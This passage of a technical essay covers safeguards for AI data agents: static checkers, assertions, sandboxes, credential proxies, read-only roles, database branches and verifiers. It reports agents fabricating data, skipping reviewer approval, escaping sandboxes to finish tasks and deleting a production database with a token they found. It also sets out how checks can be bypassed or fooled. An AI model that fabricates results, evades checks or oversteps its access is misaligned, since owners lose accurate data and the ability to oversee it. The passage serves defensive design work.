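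### Checking code before it runs

A static checker examines code without running it. Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues (2026), in *CMIP-Forge*, describe one in the climate archive system whose agents had invented and swapped data. The system turns each block of the agent's code into a syntax tree and searches the tree for patterns such as these:

| pattern | response |
|---|---|
| a variable named after a climate model receives random numbers | blocks the code |
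| an image-processing filter measures gradients on a map of climate data | blocks the code |
| a plain average over latitude and longitude, which gives the poles too much weight | warns the agent |
| a constant shift to the data, or chart limits set by hand | warns the agent |

The developers included the last pattern because it often hides an attempt to force a baseline or push awkward values off the chart. It can also be a legitimate correction, which may be why the checker only warns about it.

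The shop could write a similar rule that blocks any line assigning random numbers to a name containing "revenue". It would catch this:

```
revenue["2026-03-04"] = np.random.normal(250, 10)
```

The tree for this line has an assignment with `revenue` on the left and a call to a random-number generator on the right, so the checker stops the code before it runs. If the agent first stored the random number under the name `x` and then copied `x` into the table, this simple rule would miss it. A better checker could follow the value from line to line and catch that too. But neither would catch this:

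```
revenue = revenue.asfreq("D").interpolate()
```

The line of code adds a row for every missing day and fills it with a value on a straight line between its neighbours. For 4 March that gives 250. The code contains neither a random number nor the number 250, so a rule against typed-in results, which Kuznetsov and colleagues also propose, would not catch it either. If the shop banned `interpolate`, the agent could still average the two neighbouring days. The ban would also block legitimate uses, such as filling a gap in a temperature series.

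A checker finds only the patterns someone has given it. The climate group added several of its checks only after seeing what agents did. Some mistakes leave no pattern in the code. Kuznetsov and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares the year 1998 in a climate simulation with the real weather of 1998. Most simulations of this kind don't reproduce the weather of particular years, so the comparison is invalid, but its code looks like the code for any other comparison. They argue that the data would need a label stating what they can be compared with.

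### Tested functions and checks during the run

Developers can also make the right method easier to use than the wrong one. Pantiukhin and colleagues load tested functions into the agent's Python environment, such as one that averages over a map with the correct weights. Kuznetsov and colleagues would let an agent depart from such functions only through an explicit override that the system logs. Without such a requirement, a tested function helps only if the agent calls it.

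Run-time assertions are conditions that a program tests as it runs, stopping if one is false. For instance, when climate data move from one grid to another, the total amount of rain should stay the same. Similarly, the shop's `daily_revenue` total should equal its `clean_orders` total. The four clean orders add up to 700, but the extra 250 brings the revenue table to 950, so the assertion stops the run. It does so whether the agent typed the extra number, drew it at random or interpolated it.

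This check covers far more cases than the rule about random numbers because it tests the result rather than how the agent wrote the code. It still misses last year's file, which adds 190 to both tables, so both totals are 890 and the assertion passes. An invented order in `clean_orders` would pass in the same way. The check also offers no protection if the agent can edit it.

CMIP-Forge also prints the minimum, mean, maximum and size of the data each time code runs, and passes these figures to two reviewing models from different companies. For the shop's table with the invented value, the summary would show four days, a minimum of 200, a mean of 237.5 and a maximum of 260. Nothing in these figures looks wrong unless the reviewer has already been told that one day's file is missing.

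A more basic weakness of the reviewing models was that the agent decided what to send them. Pantiukhin and colleagues demonstrated the system on seven research questions. In four of them, the agent acknowledged a reviewer's request for changes to the code but never sent the corrected code back for approval. In a fifth, on rainfall, it submitted a placeholder with a comment that the code had worked. Both reviewers rejected it, and the agent went straight to its final answer. The published figures came from a real analysis earlier in the session, but the reviewers hadn't checked that code at this step. The static checker doesn't have this weakness, because the system runs it on every block of code.

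Reviewers can also introduce errors. When both made the same false objection, the agent sometimes changed correct code to satisfy them. The developers had told it to reject criticism that contradicts the printed figures. This instruction can protect correct code, but it also leaves the agent to decide whether its reviewers are right.

One mistake got through every layer. The agent reported results from five climate models it had selected for their close match with observations, but one of the five ranked only seventh out of ten. The code ran, the numbers were plausible, and no rule compared the selection with the ranking.

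### Making code easier to review

Checks don't catch everything, so somebody still has to read the code, and strict rules about how agents write it can help. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, tested this with two versions of a 500-line Python program that behaved identically. The constrained version had to pass strict linters, which scan code for common mistakes and banned patterns without running it, and a type checker, which confirms that each function receives and returns the declared kind of value. Other tools enforced those declarations while the program ran. Its data objects could not change after creation, and the rules for each part were written next to the code instead of in a separate document.

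Winninger then planted 11 backdoors (hidden malicious changes) and had a small language model review the program one function at a time. The backdoors didn't set off the tests or the automatic checks, so only the model's review could catch them.

| version of the program | found without a lookup tool | found with a lookup tool for documentation |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 6 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| constrained | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

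The clearest gain was on three backdoors that broke rules applying to the whole program. Without the lookup tool, the reviewer found none of them in the ordinary version and all three in the constrained one. The location of the rules may explain part of this difference, since it also changed between versions. Winninger calls the results preliminary, and an earlier trial with a different review procedure found more backdoors in the ordinary version (5 of 8) than in the constrained one (4 of 8).

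In the shop example, a type checker would accept 250, just as a schema would. Making the data unchangeable would stop the script from adding a row to `revenue`, but the agent could still build a new table with the extra row. A comment beside `publish_revenue` saying that every figure must be a sum of orders wouldn't stop the agent either, but would give a reviewer a reason to reject the line.

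## Sandboxes: what isolating the agent's code protects

A comment beside `publish_revenue` can help a reviewer reject the invented 250, but only if the reviewer reads the code before it runs. A sandbox limits what code can do even if nobody has read it. It is an isolated environment where code can reach only the files, networks and other resources it has permission to use.

### What a sandbox limits

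Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe a fairly strict sandbox. Their AI research assistant runs on a research group's own machines. The Python code it writes has no network connection and cannot install packages. The code can write to one scratch folder and only read the rest of the file system. The system also caps memory, running time and the number of processes. These limits apply from the first `import` line, because importing a Python module runs code.

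The shop could set up something similar:

| what the sandbox limits | the shop's setting |
|---|---|
| files | the agent's code can read the nightly exports and the pipeline, and can write only to a folder called `output` |
| network | no connections |
| system calls (requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system) | only those that ordinary Python programs need |
| credentials | no passwords inside |
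| time and memory | ten minutes and two gigabytes |

After each run, a job outside the sandbox loads the table it finds in `output` into `daily_revenue`.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes two boundaries of a sandbox. The boundary with the machine it runs on protects the user's other files and programs, and the boundary with the network keeps data from leaving and protects outside systems from the agent. The network boundary matters more to the shop because `daily_revenue` is on a database server, not on the machine that runs the agent's code.

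In an informal survey of 68 coding-agent users by Prasakis, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex had the most developed sandbox as of July 2026. Claude Code offered one that users had to switch on, and Aider ran commands directly on the user's machine.

### Process sandboxes, gVisor and virtual machines

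A process sandbox runs the code as an ordinary program while the computer's kernel blocks certain requests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is a process sandbox built for agents. The Linux kernel enforces its fixed rules, such as which folders the code may write to. A small supervising program handles cases that depend on what the code is doing at the time, such as which web address it is contacting. Sandlock can also hold back a run's file changes until someone accepts or discards them.

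Code in a process sandbox shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel could expose the whole machine. Containers such as Docker's, which give a program its own view of the files and network, have the same weakness.

gVisor, an open-source project, puts a second kernel between the code and the real one. If a program asks for its process number, for example, gVisor answers from its own table without involving the real kernel. According to the gVisor documentation, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels to break out, and the two share no code. The drawback is that gVisor's developers have to rebuild each Linux feature themselves, and programs can't use the ones they haven't rebuilt.

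A virtual machine goes further and runs a complete operating system of its own. A program called a hypervisor controls its access to the physical computer. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates virtual machines and gVisor equally strong if people set them up correctly. It also compares their effect on speed, while Wang and Zheng compare start-up times:

| kind | kernel | start-up time | slowdown |
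|---|---|---|---|
| process sandbox | shared with the machine | about 6 ms (Sandlock) | very low |
| container | shared with the machine | about 300 ms (Docker) | low |
| gVisor | its own, running as a program | about 200 ms | medium to high |
| small virtual machine | its own | about 100 ms (Firecracker) | high |

Start-up time matters mainly for agents that run dozens of short commands a minute. In data work, file access can matter more. According to Anthropic's guide, gVisor barely slows pure calculation but makes programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. This could noticeably slow a climate analysis that reads thousands of small files, but not an analysis of the shop's six orders. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower in a healthcare deployment. This hardly affected response times, because the agents spent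 far longer waiting for the language model.

### Keeping credentials outside

The shop's agent could type 250 straight into the table because it had a database password. To avoid this, an organisation can keep the password in a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes requests for the agent:

1. The agent's code sends a request without a password.
2. The proxy compares the request with a list of what the agent may do.
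3. If the list allows the request, the proxy adds the password and forwards it.
4. The proxy returns the result to the agent's code.

Because the password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't copy it into a script or use it to open its own connection. Anthropic originally ran its hosted agents' code in the same container as their credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company moved the credentials out rather than just narrowing each one's rights. Narrowing them would have meant guessing what Claude couldn't do with limited rights, and such guesses go out of date as models improve.

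However, every request that the proxy forwards still has the database account's permissions. If the proxy accepts any SQL and the account can write to `daily_revenue`, the agent can insert 250 without seeing the password. To prevent this, the shop would also need to make the account read-only or have the proxy accept only certain queries.

It can be hard to block harmful requests without also blocking harmless ones. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied coding agents in sandboxes without network access, where a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests for them. In tests with planted malicious instructions, restrictive sandboxing prevented all observed harm, but the agents succeeded in only 6 of 8 harmless cases in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in the other. A filter on the contents of requests kept all the useful work but missed two attacks. Requiring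 reports to match an exact format stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports that differed only in formatting. Singh and Srinivasa fixed this by allowing for such differences, though they tested the fix in only four runs.

### How Anthropic contains Claude

Companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, as Willison (2026) complains. He praises Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, as an exception. It covers three products:

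| product | where its code runs | isolation | what a mistake can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | Anthropic's servers | a gVisor container that lasts for one session | that container |
| Claude Code, for programmers | the user's computer | a process sandbox | the project folder |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | the user's computer | a virtual machine | the folder the user shares |

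Anthropic chose each product's isolation partly by how well its users can supervise an agent. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and checked each one less carefully as they saw more. The process sandbox lets Claude Code write inside the project folder without asking and blocks the network by default, which cut requests by 84%.

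Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge whether a command is safe, so Cowork has a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. The shop's manager is in much the same position, and would probably approve an `INSERT` statement if the agent said it would fix the dashboard.

Most of the security faults Anthropic reports were in software it wrote itself, while the standard components held up. Claude Code used to act on some of a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. Cowork's network filter checked where a request was going but not whose account it used, so files could leave through an approved service. Anthropic has fixed both faults. It now treats permission to reach an address as permission to use everything available there. By the same reasoning, letting the sandbox connect to the shop's database to read `orders` also permits any write that the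 database account allows.

The virtual machine also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can export a log of events from Cowork afterwards, but they can't watch live. A sandbox can hide an agent's steps from lineage software in the same way, unless the system records those steps separately.

A light sandbox may not be enough to prevent workarounds, even though they don't involve an attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox simply to complete a task. In 2026, Claude models also gained access to real computer systems because of a misconfigured test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

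### ActPlane

Most sandboxes allow or refuse access to particular files and addresses. They can't enforce a rule like "run the tests before committing code", which depends on what the agent did earlier. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files for agents in 64 popular software projects. About 16% of the rules depended on the order of events or on where data came from, and 81% of the projects had at least one such rule.

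Their system, ActPlane, enforces these rules inside the Linux kernel. A language model translates each instruction into a short formal rule, and a compiler converts the rule into a form the kernel can use. The kernel checks the rule whenever a process starts a program, opens or changes a file, or makes a connection. An agent can add rules for itself, but it can't weaken rules loaded before it started.

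If the shop let its agent start the publishing job, it could use a rule like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule pipeline-before-publish:
  block exec "publish"
  if AGENT unless after exec "run_pipeline" exits 0
  since write "output/revenue.csv"
```

The rule stops the agent from publishing if anything has changed the revenue file since the pipeline last finished successfully. If the agent ran the pipeline and then added the 250 to the file, it could not publish the result. Hiding the edit inside another script wouldn't help, because that script's writes also go through the kernel. But the rule would still let the agent publish if it had added the 250 to the pipeline's own query, or substituted last year's file before running the pipeline.

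ActPlane also attaches labels to data. A process that reads the orders file gets a label, which it passes to every file it writes afterwards. Ang and colleagues' objection to low-level tracking applies here too, because a file with a hard-coded 250 can get the same label as one with a real total.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 examples of agents' work, 114 of which broke a rule. It detected 77% of the violations, while three methods that check an agent's tool calls detected 34% to 40%. Most of the difference came from violations inside scripts or other files that looked harmless. ActPlane also wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 examples that followed the rules, mostly because the model had written rules that were too broad.

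The agent complied in 98% of the detected cases when ActPlane's refusal included the rule it had broken and how to comply, but in only 31% when the refusal came without an explanation.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. The build slowed more because it starts many more processes and uses files much more heavily. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. No rule was broken during these measurements, so they don't include the time spent handling violations.

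ActPlane doesn't inspect the contents of files, and it can't detect changes made inside a database service. In a separate test on 361 workplace tasks, it stopped 78 of 106 unsafe actions, and the ones it missed included database changes. It could block the shop's agent from connecting to the database, but once it allowed the connection, it couldn't detect whether the agent had changed the row for 4 March.

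### Confinement and valid derivation

A sandbox controls where an agent's actions can have effects, but it does not ensure that the agent derived its results properly. Fischer and colleagues write that running the code "does not verify that the result is correct", so the code can still fail silently.

Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an invalid result made from legitimate data. An analysis subtracted a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model) from a climate model's projections. It treated the difference as climate change, but that also included the climate model's systematic error. The usual method subtracts the same model's simulation of the past. A sandbox could not have prevented the mistake without blocking data that the analysis had good reason to use.

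The shop's sandbox would block some of the four shortcuts but not others:

| shortcut | does the sandbox block it? | what this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| substitution | sometimes | whether the agent can read last year's files |
| fabrication | no | nothing, because the agent must be able to write figures to `output` |
| bypass write | yes | having no route to the database and no password inside |
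| check tampering | yes | keeping the check outside the sandbox or making it read-only |

The agent can no longer write the payment company's 130 directly to `daily_revenue`. But if it can read the statement, it can write the 130 to `output`, and the loading job will publish it with no record of its source. An invented 250 would reach the dashboard the same way. The sandbox forces every change through one folder, where the shop can check the data before publishing it, but the shop has to add that check itself.

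The shop could prevent the substitution by giving the agent only the exports for the days it needs. That would cause problems if the manager also wanted a comparison with last year. Tampering with the checks is easier to prevent without getting in the way of useful work. According to *Harness Engineering*, for example, Codex keeps certain folders read-only even inside a folder that the agent can change.

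A strict sandbox may even make fabrication more likely. In two of the climate systems, agents invented data after their downloads had failed, and in a sandbox with no network connection every download fails. The shop's agent couldn't fetch the missing export from the web shop, so it would have no honest way to get the refresh to pass. None of these studies tested whether isolation increases fabrication, but the shop could reduce the risk by replacing the bare connection error with an instruction to report the missing file and stop.

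## Restricted write access: branches, transactions and checked merges

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an API token in an unrelated file and sent one request. Nine seconds later the production data was gone, along with the backups on the same volume.

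PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Accounts of the credential differ. Crane says he created the token to add and remove web domains, and that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes. He says "every token is effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine, but says that narrower tokens existed and that Railway's set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to create. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also describes a broadly scoped token, but Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it was a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud. TechSpot's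 *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says the agent was allowed to work with production-level access, which suggests that somebody had granted it. The founder and the hosting company both describe a Railway token that the agent found, so that version is probably right.

In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The show was weeks from release, and the agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera has collected 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved.

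Both agents had more access than their work required. PocketOS's agent was working on a task in staging, but the token also let it delete production volumes. The television agent could delete the finished edit, which few tasks would require.

### Least privilege and read-only roles

The principle of least privilege is to give each person or program only the permissions its task needs. Railway's tokens can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment such as staging. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If the agent's token had covered only staging, Railway would presumably have refused the request. Crane also wants tokens that limit the kind of operation, so that a token for managing domains can't delete anything.

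Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were in its dashboard. This works well for deletions, because customers notice immediately when a database disappears. A 48-hour window would help much less with the shop's invented 250, which might go unnoticed for weeks.

For a database, the simplest form of least privilege is a read-only role, an account that can query tables but not change them. The shop could create one like this:

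```
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, clean_orders, daily_revenue TO shop_agent;
```

The role has permission to read rows (`SELECT`) but not to insert, update or delete them, so the database rejects any attempt to write 250 into `daily_revenue`. It also rejects legitimate repairs, so if the agent found the missing export, somebody else would have to load it. An owner who wants agents to make repairs has to let them write somewhere, and a separate version of the data is safer than the live tables.

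### Copy-on-write branches and atomic merges

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a "named, isolated, and independently mutable database state" that starts from an existing one. Changes on the branch don't affect the original. Most systems create branches by copy-on-write. A new branch at first only points to the original's files. When the agent changes something, the system writes the changed part to a new file and points the branch to it, while the original still points to the old file.

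This lets a database create branches quickly and with little extra storage. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database with built-in branching that cloned a 100-gigabyte table in 0.2 seconds, using about 300 kilobytes of extra space. Copying the rows in the ordinary way took 115 seconds and 34 gigabytes.

A merge publishes a branch's changes to another branch, usually the production branch, called `main`. Both branches may have changed since they split, so Git4Data compares each with their common starting point. It keeps changes that don't overlap and offers three policies for rows that both sides changed. Suppose the shop's agent writes 250 for 4 March on a branch while an engineer enters the correct 130 on `main`. `FAIL` stops the merge, `SKIP` keeps the 130, and `ACCEPT` replaces it with the agent's 250.

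A merge is atomic if all its changes take effect together or none do. Databases have long offered the same guarantee for transactions, which are groups of reads and writes treated as one unit. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026) explains why that isn't enough for pipelines in a lakehouse, a platform that keeps tables as files in cloud storage and processes them with separate engines. Lakehouses usually guarantee atomic changes only for one table at a time. If the shop's pipeline rewrites `clean_orders` and then crashes before updating `daily_revenue`, each table is valid but the revenue no longer matches the orders, and anyone who reads both tables gets data from two different runs.

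### How a Bauplan run works

Bauplan, the company behind GitLake, built its lakehouse around branches and merges. Tagliabue and Greco both work there, and Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, describe how people and agents write pipelines for it. Each step is a function that takes one or more tables and returns a table. In simplified form, the shop's pipeline would look like this:

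```
@bauplan.model(materialization="REPLACE")
@bauplan.python("3.11", pip={"pandas": "2.0"})
def clean_orders(orders=bauplan.Model("orders")):
    return keep_paid(drop_duplicates(orders))

@bauplan.model(materialization="REPLACE")
@bauplan.python("3.11", pip={"pandas": "2.0"})
def daily_revenue(clean=bauplan.Model("clean_orders")):
    return sum_by_day(clean)
```

The lines that start with `@` declare the versions of Python and its packages that the function needs, and that its result replaces the stored table. The function's arguments declare its input tables. It doesn't open files or connect to a database, because the platform fetches the inputs and stores the output. Functions also run in isolation with no internet access, much like the sandboxed code in the previous section.

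A run then goes through these steps, which Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, set out as a protocol:

1. The platform creates a temporary branch from the target branch, such as `main`.
2. It runs the functions in order and writes each output table to the temporary branch.
3. It runs the owner's tests on that branch.
4. If nothing has failed, it merges the branch into the target in one step and deletes it.

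If a function crashes or a test fails, the merge does not happen. The dashboard keeps reading the tables from the last successful run, and the temporary branch stays open so an engineer can look at the unfinished tables.

This design records lineage with almost no extra work. Bauplan gives each run an identifier and stores with it a copy of the pipeline's code and the commit the run started from, which fixes the contents of every table at that moment. The function arguments show how the tables are linked. An engineer who doubts a figure can look up its run, open a new branch from the same starting commit and run the same code again.

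The saved code also shows which line produced a figure such as the 250, which versions of the table alone can't show. But the record is only as detailed as the functions. Sheng and colleagues write that "anything can happen" within a function, provided it takes and returns tables. The declared lineage would still trace a made-up row to `clean_orders`, and somebody would have to read the code to discover that it was made up.

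### Verifiers and proof-carrying code

Bauplan calls the test that decides on a merge a verifier. It is a program that takes a branch as input and returns yes or no. The owner writes it, since only the owner knows what the tables should look like. For the shop it could be:

```
def verifier(branch):
    revenue = read("daily_revenue", branch)
    orders  = read("clean_orders", branch)
    return (has_every_day(revenue)
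            and all_above_zero(revenue)
            and total(revenue) == total(orders))
```

The first two conditions repeat the dashboard's check, and the third is the comparison of totals described earlier as a run-time assertion.

Tagliabue and Greco took the idea from research in the 1990s on running programs from strangers. In proof-carrying code, the owner of a computer first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may only use memory it has permission to use. The program's author must then supply a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the computer can check this proof quickly and without consulting anyone else, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program. Necula and Lee's 1998 paper on the method was titled *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code*.

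Bauplan keeps the division of labour but does not require a proof. The agent supplies a branch, and the verifier inspects the tables on it. Tagliabue and Greco acknowledge that such verifiers check what the business expects of its tables more than formal properties. A valid proof rules out every violation of the policy, whatever the program's author intended, but passing the verifier shows only that one set of tables met the conditions the owner thought of.

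### The repair experiment

Tagliabue and Greco tried the arrangement on a broken pipeline. They recreated a real fault from the release of NumPy 2.0, a numerical package, which had crashed programs that used an older version of pandas. An agent had to repair the pipeline. It could read logs, query tables, create branches and start runs through an MCP server. A verifier outside the agent's control then decided whether the branch could be merged into `main`.

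In a sample run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent read the logs, changed the declared packages and tested the repair on a branch made from production data. Other models did worse, and some, including GPT-5-mini, failed, but the failures didn't disrupt the lakehouse.

Tagliabue and Greco call this a feasibility demonstration, not a benchmark. They report no success rates and tested only one kind of fault. The agent could fix that fault without a workaround, because the right package versions existed and it could declare them. The shop's agent may have no such fix if the export for 4 March is lost, so the experiment shows that failed repairs can stay contained but provides little evidence about workarounds.

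### What Bauplan learned in production

Bauplan's customers now create branches far faster than people could by hand. *GitLake* (Sheng et al.) reports hundreds of thousands of new branches a week, with 95% of them ready within about 80 milliseconds. In Bauplan's own benchmarks, the closest Snowflake and Databricks features were about 100 times slower.

The company counted about ten conflicts in every 100,000 merge attempts. It says conflicts are rare because code generates the tables, so two branches collide only when people or agents change the same code at once. But a merge without a conflict can still be wrong. Gou and colleagues warn that changes to different rows can together break a rule that neither breaks alone. Suppose one of the shop's agents recovers the missing order from a backup and another recovers it from the payment company, under a different order number. Each branch correctly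 gives revenue of 130 for 4 March, but after both merges the shop has two orders and revenue of 260. Testing each branch separately can't reveal this, so the shop would also have to test the combined tables, with a rule that can recognise the two orders as one.

Sheng and colleagues expect checking to become the bottleneck soon, because agents can produce branches faster than people can review them. They have tried letting users query several unmerged branches at once, which gives faster but partial answers. They have also had to write special instructions for agents, because language models still have trouble with some details of the lakehouse. For instance, after a failed run, an agent may recompute everything when it could resume from the last good table.

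### A counterexample from a formal model

Bauplan's developers also tested their design with Alloy, a tool that takes a logical description of a system and searches for sequences of events that break the system's rules. Their model contains tables, snapshots, commits, branches and runs. They assumed that changes to single tables work correctly and checked whether a pipeline could still leave `main` in a mixed state.

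Alloy found that it can. In terms of the shop, the sequence goes like this:

1. A run writes a new `clean_orders` to its temporary branch and crashes before it reaches `daily_revenue`.
2. The temporary branch stays open for inspection.
3. A second agent sees it, creates its own branch from it and adds a stock forecast.
4. The second agent's run succeeds and merges into `main`.

`main` now holds the new `clean_orders` from the failed run and the old `daily_revenue`, although no single step looks wrong. Temporary branches were meant to prevent this mixture. The platform could hide failed branches from other users, but then nobody could resume a long run from the tables it had already finished. In *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, Sheng and colleagues leave this choice to future work and call their design "(almost)" correct.

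### How databases cope with many branches

Most organisations don't use Bauplan, so it matters whether ordinary databases can handle branches at the rate agents create them. For *BranchBench*, Ang and colleagues built five workloads in which agents repeatedly create a branch, change the data and evaluate the result. They gave each of six systems two hours per workload. None completed all five. The two most capable were Neon and Dolt:

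| workload | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|
| developing software | 25 of 100 steps | completed |
| finding the change that caused a fault | completed | completed |
| cleaning data | 26 of 200 steps | completed |
| searching a tree of possible plans | 33 of 1,000 steps | 170 of 1,000 steps |
| simulating 1,000 possible futures | 348 of 1,000 steps | did not finish |

Neon gives each branch its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast but makes creating a branch about 25 times slower than in Dolt. Its cloud service also allowed only 20 active branches at once. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads can become thousands of times slower as branches and changes accumulate. An owner comparing alternative repairs would want to combine data from several branches in one query, but neither system could do that.

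Newer systems do better. Git4Data ran four of the workloads 8 to 19 times faster than Dolt. It also finished a simulation with 1,000 agents in 400 seconds, while Dolt did not finish within two hours. *Chronos* (2026) reports that its system completed every BranchBench workload tried, and the system can branch several kinds of data store together. The systems' own developers produced both sets of results. Gou and colleagues also used far more data but fewer steps than the original benchmark, so the times aren't directly comparable.

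An agent that repairs one table needs one branch, which all these systems can provide. The limits matter more to an organisation that wants agents to try hundreds of alternatives.

### Does the agent still need to be trustworthy?

Tagliabue and Greco argue that agents can't damage production data in their system. Unfinished runs don't reach `main`, an owner can withhold permission to merge so that a person has to review the change, and people can always restore an earlier commit. For silent bugs, they claim only that agents can't publish more of them than humans can.

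The argument about unfinished runs is convincing, apart from the counterexample that Alloy found. But much depends on who has permission to merge. In a sample program in *GitLake*, one script creates a branch, runs the pipeline, calls the check and merges. An agent with permission to run that script could write another that skips the check. The platform therefore has to run the verifier itself and refuse merges from the agent, as in the repair experiment. The agent's other credentials matter too, since a branch of PocketOS's database wouldn't have protected the company from an agent with a token that could delete the volume underneath it.

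An agent can also pass a verifier with wrong data, because a verifier checks only a limited set of conditions. The shop's verifier, for example, would accept an invented order in `clean_orders`, because the two totals would still match. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the one branches solve. Branches protect the state of a system while an agent experiments, but an agent with legitimate access can still insert invented records that then spread.

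Restoring an earlier commit restores only the data the platform stores. PocketOS's payment provider, Stripe, had its own records of the newest customers and kept billing them even though they were missing from the restored database. If the shop orders stock based on the 250, undoing the merge won't cancel the order or recall the email to the supplier. Ang and colleagues suggest that outside services would have to offer versions of their own, or that the system would have to imitate those services during experiments. Bauplan avoids the problem inside its functions by blocking their internet access, but the dashboards and programs that read the merged tables can still send emails and make payments.

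Even on one machine, a branch can leave out state that the agent uses. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that tries different database designs from a Python session. If the system branches only the database, the Python session may still hold the old table layout. If it branches only the Python session, the agent's experiments change the shared database.

Human reviewers can catch some of what verifiers miss, but they tire and could come to approve merges as readily as Claude Code's users approved permission requests. It can help to show them exactly what changed. Git4Data can list the rows that differ between two versions, so the shop's reviewer would see a single new row for 4 March and could ask where it came from. A change to a million rows is much harder to review this way. Gou and colleagues suggest that an agent could read the list of differences and decide on the merge, but that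 would mean trusting a second agent, and nobody has tested how well it works.

### The missing day on a branch

Suppose the shop moves its pipeline to Bauplan, doesn't let the agent merge and has the platform run the verifier. The agent can no longer make a bypass write, because it has no database password and only runs can change `daily_revenue`. To use the 130 from the payment company's statement, it has to put the number into a function. The saved code will then contain the 130, but not where it came from unless the agent adds a comment.

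Tampering with the checks is just as hard if the verifier is outside the project. If the shop keeps the verifier in the same folder as the pipeline's functions, the agent can edit both. The dashboard's own check needs the same protection.

The agent can still substitute data, but the lineage may be more accurate. If last year's orders are in a table called `orders_2025`, the agent can change the cleaning function to read that table and shift the dates. It then has to declare the table as an input, so the lineage shows that the 190 came from last year. This safeguard works only if the agent can't write to `orders`. If it can load files into `orders` on its branch, last year's rows will look like this year's export, and the lineage will be false again.

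Fabricated data passes the checks most easily. If the agent adds an invented order of 250 to the cleaning function's output, the verifier will still find a figure for every day and two matching totals. An engineer who opens the saved code will see the invented order, but the merge may already have put the 250 on the dashboard.

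## Rules on how data may be derived

A database could reject the invented order when the agent tried to add it, if it checked which stored rows each new row came from. Ordinary database safeguards don't check this, since access control limits only who may read or write a table, and integrity constraints limit only what a stored row may look like. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) proposes another safeguard, the derivation rule, which restricts how a query may compute its output rows from its input rows.

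### What permissions and constraints miss

Their main example is an agent that prepares tax returns. It reads a table of card receipts, `Receipts`, and fills a table of business expenses, `Expenses`, with this query:

```
INSERT INTO Expenses
SELECT id, item, cost, predictbizuse(*) FROM Receipts
```

The function `predictbizuse` estimates how much of each purchase was for business. The query runs without errors, but the result also has to meet three requirements:

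- Every expense must derive from a real receipt.
- One user's receipts must stay private, so any released figure has to combine several users' receipts.
- Under US tax law, at most half the cost of a meal is deductible.

Suppose receipt 3 is for a meal and the function returns more than 50%. According to DAPLab, the Columbia University lab where Summers and Wu work, the usual safeguards don't block the row. An access rule can't hide the receipt, because the agent has to consider every receipt. A constraint on `Expenses` can't enforce the limit, because the limit depends on the receipt's category, which is stored only in `Receipts`. DAPLab adds that the agent ignored the limit even when the prompt stated it.

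The shop has the same problem. An agent that maintains `daily_revenue` needs permission to read `clean_orders` and to write revenue figures. A constraint that requires those figures to be positive would still accept 250.

### Provenance polynomials

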